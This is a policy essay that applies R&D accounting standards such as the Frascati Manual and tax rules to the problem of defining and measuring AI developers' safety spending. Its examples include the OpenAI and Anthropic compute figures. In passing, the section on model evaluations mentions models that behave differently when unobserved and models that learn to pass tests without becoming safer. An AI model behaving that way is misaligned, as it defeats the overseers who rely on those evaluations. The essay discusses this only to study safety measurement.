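# Research and development accounting standards as templates for defining AI safety work

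## Safety spending claims and the standards that define research and development

Research and development (R&D) accounting is the set of rules that statisticians, tax authorities and accountants use to decide which work counts as R&D and what it cost. The international standard for defining and measuring R&D is the Frascati Manual, first issued in 1963 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Tax and accounting rules with their own definitions followed.

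AI developers now make similar statements about a narrower category, AI safety, which is work to keep AI systems from causing harm. A safety spending claim is a public statement that some amount or share of a developer's money, staff or computing goes to this work. Most of a developer's other research is capability work, which aims to make a system more able or more useful, whatever its effect on safety. No agreed rule separates the two, so each developer picks its own definition. As a result, outsiders cannot compare companies' figures or always tell whether a company has kept its word. A promise by OpenAI and a measurement by Anthropic show how much the lack of a rule matters.

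### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team named Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The company committed to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Compute" means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips called GPUs.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to the promised amount. The team used the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, later cited a New Yorker report that the team's share of computing power was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

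OpenAI may well have broken its promise, but the wording makes that hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never set a clear metric for the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, the share that the New Yorker reported would have been on schedule, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The refused requests and the closure of the team are better evidence against OpenAI than the percentage is.

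In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that its commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company and that it was still upholding it. The original announcement had introduced the computing power and the new Superalignment team together. If the commitment did cover the whole company, the computing power that went to Superalignment doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promise, because pre-release product tests or filters for harmful requests might also count towards the 20%.

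*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 2025 memo from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's "compute budget", which is a far larger promise than 20% of the compute "secured to date". The compute secured to date is a fixed quantity, whatever OpenAI had bought or contracted for by July 2023, while a budget is renewed each period, and budgets in this industry grow very fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year.

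A hypothetical example illustrates the gap. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, used 100 units in the first year of the pledge, and tripled its use every year after that, it would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units over four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Units for safety over four years | Share of all computing used |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 quantity, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |
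| 20% of the 2023 quantity, again in each year | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's budget | 800 | 20% |

The largest reading of the promise is forty times the smallest. Contracts OpenAI had signed by July 2023 may have covered more than a year's use, which would narrow the gap. The gap would widen if measured in computing, because You's estimates are in dollars and a dollar buys more computing each year. Either way, a company could keep the promise it made and still fall far short of the one ARI described.

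### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026. It set out three measurements: how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, a figure that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also reported. Research and development computing excludes the computing that serves paying customers, so safety work's share of the company's total computing was smaller than 6%.

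The fullest account of what Anthropic counted as safety research is *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic called its estimate conservative and said it excluded both work that improved capability and safety together and the computing behind safety classifiers, which are models that screen conversations for dangerous requests. These exclusions make the definition of safety work strict, and a looser one would have produced a larger, more flattering number.

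Anthropic cautioned that a share of computing does not directly represent its overall effort on safety, because safety research usually needs much less computing than training a leading model. This is fair, since a small group can spend months examining one model's behaviour while using very few chips, and safety's share of salaries might be much higher than 6%. The caveat is also convenient for a company with a low number, and a published share of staff time would let readers judge how much weight to give it.

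Anthropic justified measuring compute by calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chip usage logs show how many hours a job ran, but they don't record the intention behind it, so they cannot by themselves settle whether the job was safety research.

IT之家 reported a second figure of about 12% as safety's share of the research that AI performs. EconoTimes interpreted the same 12% as the share of research computing that went to AI-performed work. Repeating the figure in either sense without its definition could mislead.

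Anthropic's 6% figure is based on one week that it chose and on its own sorting, and no outside evaluator has yet verified it. The figure could be quite different in a week with a large training run. Anthropic described the measurements as prototypes and acknowledged that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like this one. They would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

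### Newer disclosures and proposals

The latest figures from OpenAI and Anthropic help to show how fast capability is growing, but they do not give the share of resources devoted to safety. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

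A company is legally accountable for what it tells investors, but its stock-market filings need not include a safety spending figure to compare with the 6%. US accounting rules require it to disclose its total R&D expense, but not to divide that total between safety and capability. These rules apply to the S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, which Anthropic had filed by late October 2026, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

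Several researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for companies to report regularly how they divide their computing among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the computing they can see was used as reported and that the company has no hidden computing elsewhere. Lifland wants to slow the development of more capable AI, and a limit on capability research is of little use if a company can relabel that research as something else.

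*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure in which a company would log each job's chip-hours, owner, code and data, sort the jobs into capability and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The company would also describe a random sample of the jobs it classified as other work. The paper defines capability work very broadly, as anything that has a positive effect on capability, even if it also benefits safety.

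A hypothetical disclosure in their proposal shows how much a safety share depends on the choice of denominator, even when everyone agrees on how the work is classified. In it, capability research uses 64% of all computing, other research 4% and safeguard classifiers another 4%, while the rest serves customers or is idle. If the other research is all safety work, the company could truthfully report its safety share as 4% of all its computing or as 4/68, about 6%, of its research computing. It could also truthfully report 8/72, or about 11%, by adding the classifiers to both the numerator and the denominator of the research figure.

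Dean and Larsen think that determined companies could game their basic procedure, and that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points of total computing, the error would be larger than the whole safety share in their own example. An audit that precise could help enforce a cap on capability research, which uses a large amount of computing, but it could not do much to confirm a small safety share.

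In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted a definition that would slow AI progress when applied, that companies could not evade by redescribing their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They pointed out that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three conditions. They looked for something narrower mainly so that companies under a limit could still use their remaining computing for safety. Even so, they thought the boundaries were too fuzzy for accurate classification, and preferred to count harmless work as capability work rather than let capability work go uncounted.

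That preference makes sense for a limit, but it would not suit a statistician, because errors that all run in one direction bias the total. The best definition depends partly on how people will use the number, and the older standards differ from one another for much the same reason.

### Three families of standard

Governments use statistical manuals to add up research across an economy and compare countries. The main one is the Frascati Manual, and national statistical agencies base their surveys of companies on it. Tax rules determine who gets a subsidy. Many countries offer a research tax credit, a reduction in tax or a payment based on a company's qualifying research spending. The United States has had one since 1981. Financial accounting standards are meant to give investors a fair picture of profit, so their rules on research mainly concern when the spending is charged against profit.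 Under the international standard, IAS 38, a company charges research spending immediately, but treats development spending as an asset when it can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and likely to earn money. Under US rules, companies charge most of both immediately.

| | Who reports | Who checks | What an error costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical manuals | Companies, in reply to a government survey | Statisticians, who query odd answers | Very little |
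| Tax rules | Companies, on a tax return | The tax authority, and a court if the two disagree | Repayment with interest, sometimes a penalty |
| Financial accounting | Companies, in published accounts | Outside auditors and the securities regulator | Corrected accounts, possible fines and shareholder lawsuits |
| Safety spending claims | Developers, mostly on their own websites | Nobody with a duty to do so | Embarrassment |

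A company that answers a statistical survey gains nothing by exaggerating, so the Frascati Manual can rely on fairly general concepts and respondents' good faith. A company that claims a tax credit gets money for every extra pound or dollar of spending it can fit within the definition, so tax rules have grown detailed and tax authorities want to see records. In financial accounts, companies can have opposing incentives. Treating more spending as an asset raises a company's reported profit this year, but a company that wants to look inventive may prefer to report a large research figure.

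AI developers, like tax claimants, have a motive to overstate their safety spending, because a high figure improves their reputation. But their claims get only as much checking as survey answers, with no examiner to review them. A tax credit for safety research, which ARI has proposed, would raise the stakes. A cap on capability work would raise them much further, because a company could free computing for its main business by classifying more of its work as safety. A definition borrowed from the Frascati Manual would then face pressures that its drafters did not design it for. Dean and Larsen recognize this problem and want companies to publish their figures where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and move to financial disclosures as soon as possible.

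### Borderline and mixed-purpose projects

All three families have had to deal with two sorts of hard case, which call for different remedies.

It can be unclear whether a borderline project meets the definition at all. Building the first version of a safety classifier to screen customers' conversations was presumably research, because nobody knew in advance how well it would work. Running the finished classifier on millions of conversations a day looks more like operating a security system. The classifier clearly exists to prevent harm, but its daily operation may not be research. Anthropic left classifier computing out of its 6%, and Dean and Larsen give it a category of its own. It would belong in a total for all safety spending but not in one for safety research alone. Settling borderline cases requires a test with a yes-or-no answer.

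A mixed-purpose project serves a qualifying aim and another aim with the same work. For example, as Kaplan describes it, Anthropic follows pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. This one stage teaches the model to solve science problems and write code as well as to be honest and harmless. Few people would deny that the stage involves research and development, or that some of it concerns safety. But the same chips serve both aims in the same hours, so either answer to a yes-or-no test would be partly wrong.

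If a fifth of Anthropic's research computing went to mixed work of this kind, its safety share would be the published 6% with all of that work excluded and 26% with all of it included. Always excluding or always including mixed work would also give developers a poor incentive. If it never counts, a company can raise its safety share by moving safety training from the main run to a separate project, even if the combined run would have made the safer model. If it always counts, a company can report a whole capability run as safety spending by adding a few safety exercises to it.

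### Five rival answers

An assessor can draw the line by the content of the work, as statisticians do with the five criteria of the Frascati Manual, which include novelty and uncertainty, and pay less attention to why the company wanted it. Many tax rules and manuals also consider purpose and classify a project by its chief aim. This main-purpose test would classify the reinforcement learning stage entirely as safety or entirely as capability. A third approach, which accountants call apportionment, divides the project's cost between the two, and the result depends on how they choose the fraction.

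Legislators can also list the subjects that qualify, such as alignment or interpretability, instead of relying on general concepts, with or without an outside body to certify that a project belongs on the list. The last option is not to separate safety spending from other spending. Amazon has long declined to separate its research costs from the rest of its technology spending. Someone sceptical of reporting safety's share of spending could similarly argue that safety work is too entangled with other work for any percentage to mean much, and that a developer should describe its safety projects without giving one.

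## Defining the work by its content: the five Frascati criteria

The Frascati Manual has classified work by its content since its first edition. In 1963 it distinguished R&D from other work by "the presence or absence of an element of novelty or innovation", which excluded work that followed an established routine (quoted in Kuusisto and Flowers, 2024, *Frascati Manual and Evolution in the Collection of Data on Work*).

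The OECD has issued six more editions since then. The latest, *Frascati Manual 2015*, defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. The definition covers basic research, which has no particular use in view; applied research, which has a practical aim; and experimental development, which produces new knowledge while making or improving a product or process.

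The OECD's 2015 Frascati Manual lists five criteria, all of which a project must meet to count as R&D. The project must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Earlier editions left much of this test implicit.

### What each criterion excludes

A novel project aims at findings that are new to the company and that nobody in its industry already uses. The OECD excludes copying, imitation and reverse engineering, so an AI developer that rebuilds a competitor's published safety technique has not done R&D, even if the result is useful. Repeating an earlier experiment can qualify if the new result differs from the original. Novelty is hard to judge in an industry that keeps its methods secret, because the company and the statistician may not know what competitors already use.

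A creative project pursues new ideas that improve on existing knowledge, which rules out routine changes to products. Developing a new method for a routine task can still count. For example, a project to develop a new way of processing data may be R&D, although processing data is not.

Uncertainty means that nobody can determine precisely at the start what the project will achieve or what it will cost. Doubt about whether a method will work or how long it will take qualifies. Building a prototype to find out whether a risky design works is R&D, but building a pre-production unit to obtain a legal certificate is not.

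Systematic work has a plan, a budget and records of what people did and found. The last criterion, that results be transferable or reproducible, requires the company to write them down so that other researchers could use them, but not to publish them. An AI developer's secret safety research therefore qualifies if the company documents it properly, and so does a failed project, because a record of what did not work is also knowledge.

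The manual illustrates the criteria with pairs of activities that the same people might do with much the same equipment. A routine autopsy to find the cause of death is medical care, but a special investigation of a death to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D. Keeping a daily temperature record is not R&D, but investigating new ways to measure temperature is.

### Borderline cases, from prototype to after-sales service

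A product passes gradually from research into ordinary business, and the OECD gives statisticians a table of borderline activities to help them decide where R&D ends. Several of these activities have close counterparts at an AI developer. The drafters did not have AI models in mind, however, and the right-hand column here is only an analogy.

| Activity | OECD's treatment | Possible counterpart at an AI developer |
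|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Include, as long as the main objective is further improvement | Trial versions of a new safety classifier |
| Trial production | Include only full-scale testing that leads to further design and engineering | A limited release that sends a model back for redesign |
| Data collection | Exclude, unless it is an integral part of R&D | Keeping logs of users' conversations |
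| Routine tests | Exclude, even if R&D staff carry them out | Running a standard test suite on each new model |
| Routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations | Exclude | Filing the regular safety reports that a law requires |
| After-sales service and trouble-shooting | Exclude, except for "feedback" R&D | Fixing faults that users report |
| "Feedback" R&D | Include | Research into a new kind of failure that appears after launch |

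R&D on a prototype ends once the company has made the necessary modifications and finished testing. Building more copies to meet an urgent commercial, military or medical need is not R&D, even if the research team builds them. Who does the work matters little, so routine tests do not count as R&D just because a company assigns them to its scientists.

A military example shows how hard it can be to tell where experimental development ends. After a new fighter bomber reaches flight testing, the manufacturer may need up to ten more airframes to integrate it with the rest of an air defence system. Much of this integration is experimental development, because nobody has combined the components in this way before, but some of it is not novel. The OECD excludes the next stage, a trial batch for operational trials. If those trials reveal a problem that needs new experimental development, that work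 counts as R&D. The Frascati Manual says there is no precise cut-off and leaves the decision to "engineering judgement".

The provision for feedback R&D is especially relevant to AI, because many of a model's faults appear only when large numbers of people use it. When users find a way around a model's safeguards, blocking it with a known fix is trouble-shooting, but if no known defence works and the developer has to invent one, that work is R&D even though the product is already on sale.

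### The clinical trial convention

Drug trials are the manual's closest parallel to safety testing before a release. A company tests a new drug on volunteers in three phases before it gets permission to manufacture, and may run a fourth phase afterwards. The OECD lets statisticians treat phases 1, 2 and 3 as R&D by convention, so that countries' figures are comparable. A phase 4 trial counts only if it brings about a further scientific or technological advance.

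The convention relies on a date that anyone can check, so statisticians don't have to argue over every trial. It also shows that a test can count as R&D even if the law requires it. Regulators require drug trials, but the trials count because the OECD excludes only *routine* compliance.

A phase 3 drug trial counts as R&D, even when its method is standard, because nobody knows what that particular drug will do to people. AI developers could argue that all testing before release should count too, because nobody fully knows what a new model will do.

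The analogy is weakest on the date, because a drug company cannot choose when its regulator will approve a drug, while an AI developer in the United States needs no such approval and decides for itself when to release a model. The developer also often goes on changing the model after release. A rule that counted all testing before release would therefore let the developer influence its own figure by choosing what to call a release. Even the drug convention does not count everything done before approval. The OECD warns that companies may start marketing and process development while they wait, and that such work is not R&D.

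### Software and machine learning

Most software development is not R&D. Under paragraph 2.68 of the manual, a software project qualifies only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. The advance can be small. For example, the OECD counts new encryption and security techniques, and more efficient algorithms based on new techniques. It excludes the use of standard methods of encryption and security verification, and the addition of features to an existing program with known tools.

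These few paragraphs were too brief, and software became one of the main subjects on which people asked the OECD for clarification. Small differences of judgement about software can change national R&D totals a great deal. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft released for consultation in February 2025, reports that nearly 43% of the R&D US businesses performed in 2021 was for software products or software embedded in other products. The final version, since published, also covers machine learning, the technique of training programs on data that underlies modern AI. The draft goes through a machine learning project stage by stage.

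In the planning stage, working out the technical uncertainties counts as R&D, but dealing with legal constraints does not. The OECD adds that a company may need to do R&D to anticipate how an application will affect society, which would include some research on misuse and social harm. Preparing data counts only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project, so the cost is excluded if the company also uses the data in its everyday business.

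In the draft, the OECD considers model engineering, the stage in which developers choose a model's design and train it, to be experimental development at best in most cases. Practitioners may call this work research, but they usually apply existing libraries of models to their own data. That describes a bank or a retailer better than it describes Anthropic or OpenAI, which design and train new models themselves. The draft makes an exception for separate projects devoted solely to studying a model's features. Interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally, would fit this exception well.

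At the evaluation stage, developers test whether the model is ready for use. The draft compares this to a phase 3 trial, but does not adopt the convention that all phase 3 trials count as R&D. Whether an evaluation counts depends on whether the R&D part of the project needs it and on what kind of uncertainty it resolves. Deployment resembles a phase 4 trial and raises the same question about uncertainty. The draft presumes most strongly that monitoring and maintenance are not R&D, but it would assess the development of a new automated monitoring system as a separate project.

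An example in the draft shows that repeated training runs can qualify as R&D. The Australian government wrote this hypothetical case for companies claiming its research tax credit. A firm wants to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data, but experts could not have said beforehand which combination of variables would work. The firm trains its algorithm on one selection of variables after another, tests each for accuracy, and records its decisions and spending. It can register this series of runs as R&D because each run tests something nobody knew and the records show what the firm learned.

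The draft also reports a British rule that is more useful for AI evaluations than anything in the manual. *CIRD81960*, the UK tax authority HMRC's guidance on when software work qualifies for tax relief, bases the eligibility of testing on its purpose, because testing goes on throughout any software project. To qualify, a test must be meant "to feed back into the development, not to validate that it definitely works" after the developers have resolved the technical uncertainties.

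Early testing of small units of code usually counts as R&D, because the results go straight back to the people writing the code. Security testing counts if it helps to resolve an uncertainty, but not if it merely confirms that the product is secure. HMRC normally excludes deployment and minor fault-fixing, but R&D can start again if maintenance reveals a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

### Applying the criteria to model evaluations

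Before releasing a model, AI developers test whether it has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and whether it behaves badly when it has the chance. Suppose a team tries to invent a way to detect whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. No such test exists, the idea is original, and it may not work. If the team plans the project, keeps records and writes up the method so that colleagues can repeat it, the project meets all five criteria. The OECD likewise counts it as R&D when staff at public testing laboratories devise new or substantially improved testing methods.

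Once the test works, the developer adds it to a standard suite and runs the suite on every new model. These runs do not meet the novelty and creativity criteria, and the OECD explicitly excludes standard testing and benchmarking. Not knowing how the next model will score does not make a run research, just as not knowing tomorrow's temperature does not make reading a thermometer research. The relevant uncertainty is whether people can find or build something new, and for the test itself, that uncertainty ends when the test works.

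The amounts involved could be large. If inventing the test took 10,000 chip-hours and running it on each of twelve versions of a model took 5,000, the total would be 70,000 chip-hours. Only the first 10,000, or about 14%, would be R&D.

One example in the manual complicates this result. Routine blood tests for medical checks are not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is, even though the laboratory method may be identical. By analogy, a standard suite could count as R&D when researchers use it in a wider study, for instance to find out whether a new training method makes models more honest. The developer would need a research question and a plan, and a new model alone would not be enough.

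HMRC's rule similarly divides the work by timing. Tests during training would count as R&D, because developers use the results to decide what to change next, but a final check that a finished model meets the company's release standard would not. If the model fails that check and the developer has to find a new remedy, R&D starts again.

HMRC's rule excludes tests that do not feed back into development. This is sensible for a tax credit, which is supposed to pay for inventing things, but a measure of safety work based on it would leave out some of the most valuable tests. A model trained on its failures in a particular test may learn to pass that test without becoming any safer, so evaluators have good reason to keep some tests away from the training team and use them only on the finished model. The tests that the rule includes would count as part of the project to build the model, which is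 mostly capability work, so their status as R&D does not make them safety research.

### Research without a human researcher

The creativity criterion requires every R&D project to have a researcher. In paragraph 2.17, the OECD reasons that because R&D excludes routine changes, "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D". This requirement caused little trouble in 2015, but AI agents now do research themselves, and Anthropic measures how much of its own research they perform.

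On a strict reading, a project that AI agents conceive and carry out alone is not R&D. Excluding such projects would distort the safety share if agents did a larger proportion of one kind of research than of another. For example, a company might use 6 of its 100 units of research computing for safety, with agents working alone accounting for 3 of those 6 units and 24 of the other 94. The strict rule would leave 3 safety units out of 73, so the safety share would drop from 6% to about 4% even though the work had not changed.

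A looser reading is possible, partly because the OECD's draft on software explains "researcher" for companies as someone responsible for formulating, planning or overseeing R&D projects, while technicians carry out the tasks researchers specify. A person who approves an agent's research plan could then be the researcher, with the agent doing the technician's job. But this would mean one supervisor could qualify the output of a thousand agents after reading very little of it.

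The looser reading is still closer to the reason the OECD gave. The OECD inferred that R&D needs a human because it excludes routine work, at a time when it was fair to assume that original ideas came from people. An agent that forms a new hypothesis and tests it is doing what the criterion was meant to capture. But an automated system can also launch thousands of training runs that differ only slightly, and the draft on software warns that growing automation may make much of machine learning routine and cast doubt on whether it counts as R&D.

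It would be better to judge a safety spending claim by whether the work was original than by whether a person did it. The plans and records that the systematic criterion requires would be the evidence. Headcounts would become a poor measure of the work, because agents add to computing costs without adding to the staff. The draft already warns that statistics on R&D spending and R&D staff may move in inconsistent directions as software grows in importance.

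### The case for content tests

The best reason to classify work by its content is that an outsider can check much of it. An auditor can check whether a method already appeared in the published literature, whether the project had a plan and a budget, and whether anyone recorded the results. Finding out what a manager really wanted from the project is much harder. The criteria still depend partly on purpose, since R&D must aim at new knowledge and the OECD counts a pilot plant only while its primary purpose is R&D, but most of the evidence is in documents a company would have produced anyway.

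Content tests also make it difficult to relabel routine work as research by moving it to another department. If a company moves its content moderators into a department called Safety Research, they still do the same routine work.

The OECD has kept the substance of its definition of R&D for more than half a century, while software grew from a minor activity into a large part of all research. Machine learning required extra guidance but not a new definition. A fixed list of approved safety subjects might well be out of date within a year or two.

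These advantages matter to anyone who wants to know how much *research* a developer does. But safety work also includes a great deal that isn't research, and the criteria would exclude most of it, such as running classifiers on live conversations, repeating standard tests, watching for misuse, responding to incidents and complying with the law. This work may prevent more harm in a given year than the research does. Similarly, an airline's routine maintenance is not R&D, but any assessment of the airline's safety would need to include it.

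The omission grows as safety methods succeed. HMRC warns that software projects that once qualified as R&D may no longer do so, because the industry has since resolved the uncertainties involved. Work on a safety method will likewise stop qualifying once the method is proven. Suppose a developer spends $50 million inventing a way to monitor its agents, and $80 million running it the next year. Its safety spending has risen by 60%, but the part that counts as R&D has dropped to zero. A company that wanted to keep its published figure from falling would have a reason to continue experimenting with new safeguards when it should be deploying proven ones.

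Statisticians can accept this because the OECD treats R&D as only one of several innovation activities and has a separate manual, the Oslo Manual, for measuring the others. A safety standard based on the Frascati criteria would similarly need a second category for safety operations, with its own definition.

### Safety and capability research have similar content

A second category would not solve the larger problem, which is that the five criteria distinguish research from routine work but do not distinguish safety research from capability research. A new method for making models more honest and a new method for making them better at writing code are both novel, creative, uncertain, systematic and transferable.

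The OECD sorts research by subject in its classification of fields of research and development. The classification groups projects with similar enough content, based on the knowledge they draw on, the things or problems they study, their methods, the professions involved, and their areas of application. Safety and capability research at an AI company share much of their background knowledge, many of their methods, and often the same staff, so both would normally go under "computer and information sciences".

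Classifying R&D by field doesn't work very well for companies. The OECD notes in its software draft that businesses seldom report R&D by field, and that commercial projects combine subjects in ways that make exclusive categories difficult. The US survey's software question avoids this problem by having companies report the whole cost of any project with software applications, even if it has other applications too. Answers to this and similar questions can therefore add up to more than 100%. A developer using this method might report that 30% of its research served safety and 95% served capability. Those figures would at least show how much the two overlap, but the 30% would be an upper limit on safety research because it would include every mixed-purpose project in full.

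The problem under study and the area of application seem the most likely of the OECD's field-defining features to distinguish safety research from other AI research. The OECD classification already defines medicine by its application to human health, even though medical researchers borrow methods from chemistry, biology and statistics. Safety research could similarly be defined as research applied to preventing harm from AI systems. An assessor would then have to establish the purpose of each project, which the five criteria mostly do not require.

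## Defining the work by its main purpose

Two teams at an AI company could give a model the same hacking exercises, using identical chips. One team wants to find out whether the model is too dangerous to release. The other wants to train it to hack better, so that the company can sell it to security firms. Anyone who wants to count only the first team's work as safety has to consider each team's purpose.

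The best reason to use a main-purpose test is that it can separate safety work from capability work where the five Frascati criteria cannot. It also puts each project in a single category, so nobody has to divide a project's costs between categories. The OECD itself uses purpose to distinguish activities that look alike.

### Prototypes and pilot plants

A company developing a pump for corrosive liquids may build several prototypes and put them through accelerated wear tests with different chemicals. If a pump fails, the engineers use the results to improve the design. This work meets the OECD's condition for prototypes because its primary objective is to make further improvements. Once the company starts manufacturing, its objective is to get production going. The first pumps off the line are not R&D, even if the staff call them prototypes. Adjusting the factory's automatic welding equipment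 for maximum speed is not R&D either, although it may take a lot of skill.

A pilot plant is a trial factory that can look just like a working one. Building and running it counts as R&D as long as the main purpose is to gain experience and collect data, for example to test hypotheses, set product specifications or write operating instructions. In principle, it still counts if the company sells the output, and the company should not subtract the income from its R&D costs. A company that spent $10 million on running a pilot plant and sold $4 million of the chemicals it made would still report $10 million. Once the experimental phase ends and the plant switches to normal commercial production, it no longer counts as R&D, even if the company still calls it a pilot plant.

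An AI developer might similarly charge a small group of customers for early access to a model while studying how the model fails. By analogy with the pilot plant, the fees would not disqualify the trial. But the trial would be over if the developer had learned what it set out to learn and kept the service running for the revenue, even if the service was still labeled a "research preview".

The pilot-plant rule works best when research ends before commercial use begins. At an AI developer, the two overlap for as long as customers use the model. They also overlap at the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, which supplies electricity while engineers study it. In such cases, the OECD counts only the additional cost of the experimental part as R&D.

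### Sorting government research by objective

The OECD relies on purpose most heavily when it adds up governments' research budgets, which it sorts into 14 socioeconomic objectives, such as health, energy and defence. If a defence ministry funds research on fuel cells to power remote military posts, the OECD classifies it under defence, its primary objective, even though the content of the research is energy. The previous edition of the OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2002) has almost the same example, in which an agriculture ministry wants the fuel cells for remote forest locations and the research is classified under agriculture, forestry and fishing.

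The 2002 edition also describes a study of how potential chemical weapons affect the human body, which has human health as its subject but defence as its purpose. Research on dangerous AI abilities can be ambiguous in the same way, because a developer can study how well a model plans cyberattacks either to prevent them or to sell the ability to an army.

The OECD prefers to classify by purpose because these statistics are meant to show what governments want from research. It asks for the funder's objective, which the scientists doing the work may not know. But the funder's identity does not determine the category. When a defence ministry pays for civilian research on weather or health, the OECD classifies it under the relevant civilian objective. By the same reasoning, a project would not become safety research just because a safety team paid for it.

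Some programmes have several objectives. A government may pay for a new aircraft mainly for military reasons, but also to increase exports and help civil aviation. In reports to the OECD, it puts the whole sum under defence. Countries may record secondary objectives in their own systems. The 2015 edition acknowledges some value in this, but warns that comparisons between objectives can be misleading if they do not allow for the overlap. An AI developer could likewise publish a main and a secondary purpose for each project, which would at least show how much of its capability work it also considers useful for safety.

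In 2002 the OECD gave two further principles for cases where the primary purpose was hard to identify. Under "direct derivation", a project that exists solely to meet the technical needs of another programme belongs with that programme. Under "indirect spin-off", if someone later reworks research results for a different objective, the later work belongs under the new objective. The 2015 edition's section on objectives does not repeat either principle, but both would be useful for AI. Under direct derivation, for example, if engineers build a faster way to run experiments solely because a safety team needs it, their work belongs with safety research. Fixing a model's tendency to delete files belongs with product development if the sole reason for the fix is to put a coding product on sale.

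Derivation, which assigns research to the programme it serves, can be taken too far, since most technical work serves some other programme. Applied consistently, it would put research on building missile silos under defence and research on building hospitals under health. In 2002, the European classification that the OECD borrowed from treated construction research as derived only for defence and space programmes, and otherwise kept it in general categories. An AI developer would need a similar limit for research on chips and data centres, which serves every team in the company.

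### Australia's core and supporting activities

Australia applies a purpose test to companies that claim its research tax credit, so its courts and tribunals have had to decide what counts as evidence of purpose. Companies register their R&D activities with one agency and claim the credit from another.

Australian law divides qualifying work into core and supporting activities. Core activities are experiments whose outcome nobody can know in advance, and which the company conducts "for the purpose of generating new knowledge". This knowledge can take the form of a new or improved product. Supporting activities must relate directly to core ones, but the Federal Court of Australia confirmed in *T.D.S. Biz Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation* (2023) that they need not involve any research.

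Some supporting activities qualify only if the company undertakes them "for the dominant purpose" of supporting core R&D. This stricter test applies to activities that produce goods or services, relate directly to producing them, or are on a list of things that can never be core R&D, such as market research and complying with legal standards. *Eligibility of Activities* (2015), a factsheet on the scheme, defines the dominant purpose as the "prevailing or most influential purpose" and allows an activity to have others.

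The accounting firm PwC's *"Dominant Purpose" test in the R&D Tax Incentive* concludes from the official explanation of the law that a commercial aim does not disqualify an activity, and that an activity does not qualify merely because the research could not have happened without it.

A safety team cannot study a leading model until somebody has trained one, so a company could argue that the entire training run supports safety research. Under the Australian rule, that argument would fail if the company trained the model mainly to sell it. Without such a rule, a company could count almost all its capability spending as support for safety.

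### Moreton's failed gas plant

The leading dispute over dominant purpose arose from Moreton Resources' plan to build a 400-megawatt power station near Kingaroy in Queensland, fuelled by gas from coal burned underground. Its pilot plant broke down in March 2010, five days after it started, and contaminated the groundwater. The state ordered Moreton to shut the plant down and later allowed it only to decommission, rehabilitate and maintain the site. Moreton claimed the tax benefit for its work from 2012 to 2014, much of which was cleanup.

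The agency rejected the claim, and in 2018 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, agreed. The tribunal found that the pilot had only tested existing technology at a particular site. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia set that decision aside in *Moreton Resources Limited v Innovation and Science Australia* (2019), because knowledge about using an existing technology at a new site can be new.

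The tribunal had not accepted that one of Moreton's aims for the pilot was to show that the process could be environmentally friendly. The judges also found this view hard to reconcile with a planning document that Moreton wrote in May 2008, almost two years before the breakdown. The document said that one purpose of the pilot was to demonstrate that the process could run "in a safe and environmentally responsible manner". The judges left the tribunal to decide the dominant purpose of the clean-up, since it depended on detailed facts.

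In September 2022 the tribunal decided in Moreton's favour. *AAT Decision*, the industry department's summary of the ruling, reports the department's argument that Moreton had monitored and cleaned up the site mainly to obey the state's orders. The tribunal found that a fundamental goal of the original experiment was to learn whether the plant could operate in an environmentally safe way, and that the only purpose of the later monitoring and clean-up was to support that experiment.

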